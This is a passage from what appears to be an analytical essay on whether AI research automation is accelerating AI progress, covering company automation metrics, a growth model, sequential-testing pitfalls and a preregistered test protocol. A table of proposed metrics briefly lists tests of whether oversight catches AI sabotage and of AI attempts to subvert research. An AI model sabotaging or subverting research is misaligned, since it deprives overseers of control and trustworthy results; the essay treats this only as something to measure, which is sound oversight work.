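Small errors in those ratings would matter because most of the work is at AL3, just below the cutoff. If the raters mistook one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4, the true figure would be about 19 per cent instead of 26. If Anthropic keeps using the July task list, the index will miss new kinds of work, such as checking what AI agents have done. If it draws up a new list each time, a change in the mix of tasks could move the index even if Claude's role in each task stayed the same. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude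 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation. A good first step would be to have human raters score a random sample of the tasks.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly measure how much its staff use AI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

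None of these figures shows that progress is accelerating, because the share of research AI does and the change in the pace of progress are different quantities. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the work and does it instantly. Research then becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast, or 10 times as fast if s is 90 per cent. If s then stays at 90 per cent and better models bring no further help, the pace falls as ideas get harder to find. In the Jones model with λ and β both equal to 1, just 3.3 doublings of software quality cancel the tenfold boost. Progress could therefore be slowing at a company with highly automated research, and accelerating at one with no automation because it was buying chips at an increasing rate.

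The same formula gives a rough idea of what Anthropic's 26 per cent means. If the tasks Claude leads once took 26 per cent of researchers' time and now take none, research is 1.35 times as fast. At its usual pace, the ECI rose by about 7 points between February and August, so the speed-up is about 4 per cent more research effort per point. Self-sustaining acceleration requires about 15 per cent in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. The estimate leaves out the time Claude saves on AL3 tasks, which could be considerable, but it shows how the share of work Claude leads can jump from almost nothing to a quarter while feedback is still weak.

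According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a value of its automation metrics that would trigger limits. Until they do, they can carry on as before whatever values they measure.

### Which data would settle what

Cunningham and colleagues name the three biggest gaps that company data could fill: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies; how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI researchers; and how much AI contributes directly to research, for example the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. Data on the first two would show how fast research output and effort are growing, and those growth rates determine the return to research, r. Data on the third would replace the staff survey used to estimate that each ECI point adds 9 per cent to research effort.

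*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. The table groups them by the unknown they would help to settle.

| Metrics | Unknown |
|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score | How fast algorithms improve |
| Division of compute among research activities; compute's share of research spending | How much each input counts, and how much compute runs AI researchers |
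| Trials that compare AI, people and mixed teams; staff surveys | How much AI adds to research output, and whether safety teams gain as much as others |
| Scores on AI research tasks | Which parts of research AI could take over next |
| Researchers' use of time, from tracking software | Which human tasks now hold research up |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | How much human labour still goes into research |
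| AI's part in high-stakes decisions; lists of actions AI may take without approval | How far AI already directs research |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; misalignment tests; defects in AI-made work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether human control keeps up |

The metrics in the last two rows would provide little evidence of acceleration, but they bear on how dangerous it would be. The division of compute is especially useful for testing the models, because it would show how close companies are to the level of spending on AI researchers at which the feedback could sustain itself. Anthropic's September figures give a different division, between safety and other research. In one week of July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research.

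Chan, Padarath and colleagues caution that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. Compute's share of spending, for example, could rise because AI was replacing staff or because chips had become more expensive, and headcount data would help distinguish the two. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only industry totals. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the public now depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Companies can time these releases to look good, so a decision rule needs data that are published on fixed dates, whatever they show.

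### False alarms from repeated looks

Even with regular data, people tend to repeat the test each time a new model comes out. Suppose a researcher tests at the 5 per cent level whether the average of a series has changed, and repeats the test whenever an equally large batch of readings arrives. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that, if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5 per cent after one test, 8 per cent after two, 14 per cent after five and 25 per cent after twenty. These chances grow more slowly than for independent tests because successive tests share most of their data. But if the researcher never stops testing, a false alarm is certain eventually.

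The problem gets worse when many people watch the same chart. Analysts who find a significant bend publish it, and the rest wait for the next release, so readers mostly see the positive findings.

A simple remedy is to fix the dates of the looks beforehand and divide the 5 per cent among them. The chance of any false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the chances at the separate looks, however much data they share. A researcher who plans three looks might allow 0.5 per cent for the first, 1 per cent for the second and 3.5 per cent for the last. In a one-sided test, the estimated rise then has to exceed 2.58 standard errors at the first look, 2.33 at the second and 1.81 at the last, compared with 1.645 for a single look. This plan allows an early alarm only if the rise is very large, and keeps most of the allowance for the last look, which has the most data.

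### A protocol for one hypothesis

The following protocol tests whether the feedback is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. A researcher would have to publish the protocol and the analysis code before the first data from the test window come in.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | AI research now accelerates by itself, and this will add at least 7 points to the yearly gain in ECI |
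| Proxy and scale | Public ECI, in points, for every flagship model from a fixed list of developers, whether or not it sets a record |
| Windows | October 2024 to September 2026 as the baseline, October 2026 to September 2028 as the test |
| Input controls | Growth of training compute, research staff and chips in each window |
| Check of the cause | A randomised trial of an older against a newer model among a developer's researchers |
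| Smallest effect of interest | 7 points a year |
| Required power | 80 per cent for a true rise of 7 points |
| Looks | After 12, 18 and 24 months, with 0.5, 1 and 3.5 per cent of the error allowance |

The ECI has been gaining about 14 points a year, so the smallest effect of interest is a 50 per cent increase in that pace, to about 21 points a year. At the faster pace, a six-month safety review would span as much progress as nine months does today. The midpoints of the two windows are two years apart, so a pace that rose steadily by about 22 per cent a year would just reach this threshold.

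The test compares two periods, so only changes in the growth of inputs matter. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm of training compute adds 6.5 ECI points. If training compute grew fourfold a year in the baseline window and fivefold a year in the test window, the researcher subtracts 6.5 × ln(5/4), or 1.5 points, from the rise in the yearly ECI gain.

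Faster growth in staff and chips also speeds up algorithms, by an amount that depends on r, which nobody knows well. Each verdict must therefore hold under the assumption least favourable to it. Before declaring the claim supported, the researcher subtracts the full long-run effect with r at 1.58, the top of the range in the calibration. If these inputs together grew 3-fold a year in the baseline window and 3.5-fold in the test window, the amount subtracted is 1.58 × 6.5 × ln(3.5/3), or 1.6 points. The researcher subtracts nothing for this effect before declaring the claim contradicted.

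Suppose the developers release eight flagship models a year, scores scatter around the trend by 2 points, neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the correction for inputs has an error of 1.3 points. The estimated rise then has a standard error of 3.9 points after 12 months, 2.8 after 18 and 2.3 after 24. To support the claim, the corrected rise must exceed 10 points at 12 months, 6.5 at 18 or 4.2 at 24. The 24-month look alone has 88 per cent power to detect a true rise of 7 points, above the required 80 per cent. If noisier scores push the final standard error above 2.6 points, power falls below 80 per cent and the test cannot return a verdict of "contradicted".

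A rise in the index could come from a lucky human discovery, so the protocol also requires the randomised trial at one or more leading developers, in which the newer model has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent per ECI point. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of employees, which could make such a trial credible. The evaluators could also confirm the growth of staff and compute without publishing the figures.

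| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The corrected rise exceeds the limit at a planned look, and the trial finds at least 15 per cent per point | Supported |
| After 24 months, the corrected rise is below 3.1 points | Contradicted |
| Anything else, including a large rise without a trial | Undecided |

A rise below 3.1 points counts as "contradicted", even if it is significantly above zero. The limit comes from an equivalence test, and is set at 3.1 because 3.1 plus 1.645 standard errors is just under 7. If progress has not sped up at all, the test returns "contradicted" about 91 per cent of the time.

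The input controls can determine whether the same gain supports or contradicts the claim. Suppose the index gains 22 points a year in the test window, 8 more than before. With the modest growth of inputs described above, the inputs explain 1.5 and 1.6 of those 8 points. That leaves 4.9, which supports the claim if the trial agrees. If training compute had grown tenfold a year instead of fivefold, it alone would explain 6 of the 8 points, and the remaining 2 would contradict the claim.

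An undecided result does not justify extending the window until the answer changes, because that would add an analysis after the error allowance has been used up. A longer test needs a new protocol and data from after September 2028.

The researcher also has to plan for interruptions. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra-class models on 7 August 2026, the computing capacity allocated to them fell by a further 59 per cent within a week, but about 85 per cent of the lost capacity went to other models. A pause for one model may therefore barely reduce a company's total research. In such cases the protocol keeps its dates and relies on the input controls. If all the listed developers stop training for more than three months in total, the verdict is "undecided".

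The ECI may change. On the day of publication, the researcher saves a copy of the index and its underlying scores. If Epoch AI later adds benchmarks, corrects questions or moves the anchors, the researcher rescales the new version so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stays at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, then recalculates both windows with it. The new version replaces the old one only if it covers at least three quarters of the models in each window. As long as the old version can still measure new models, both versions must lead to the same verdict. If they disagree, or if neither can measure the best models, the verdict is "undecided".
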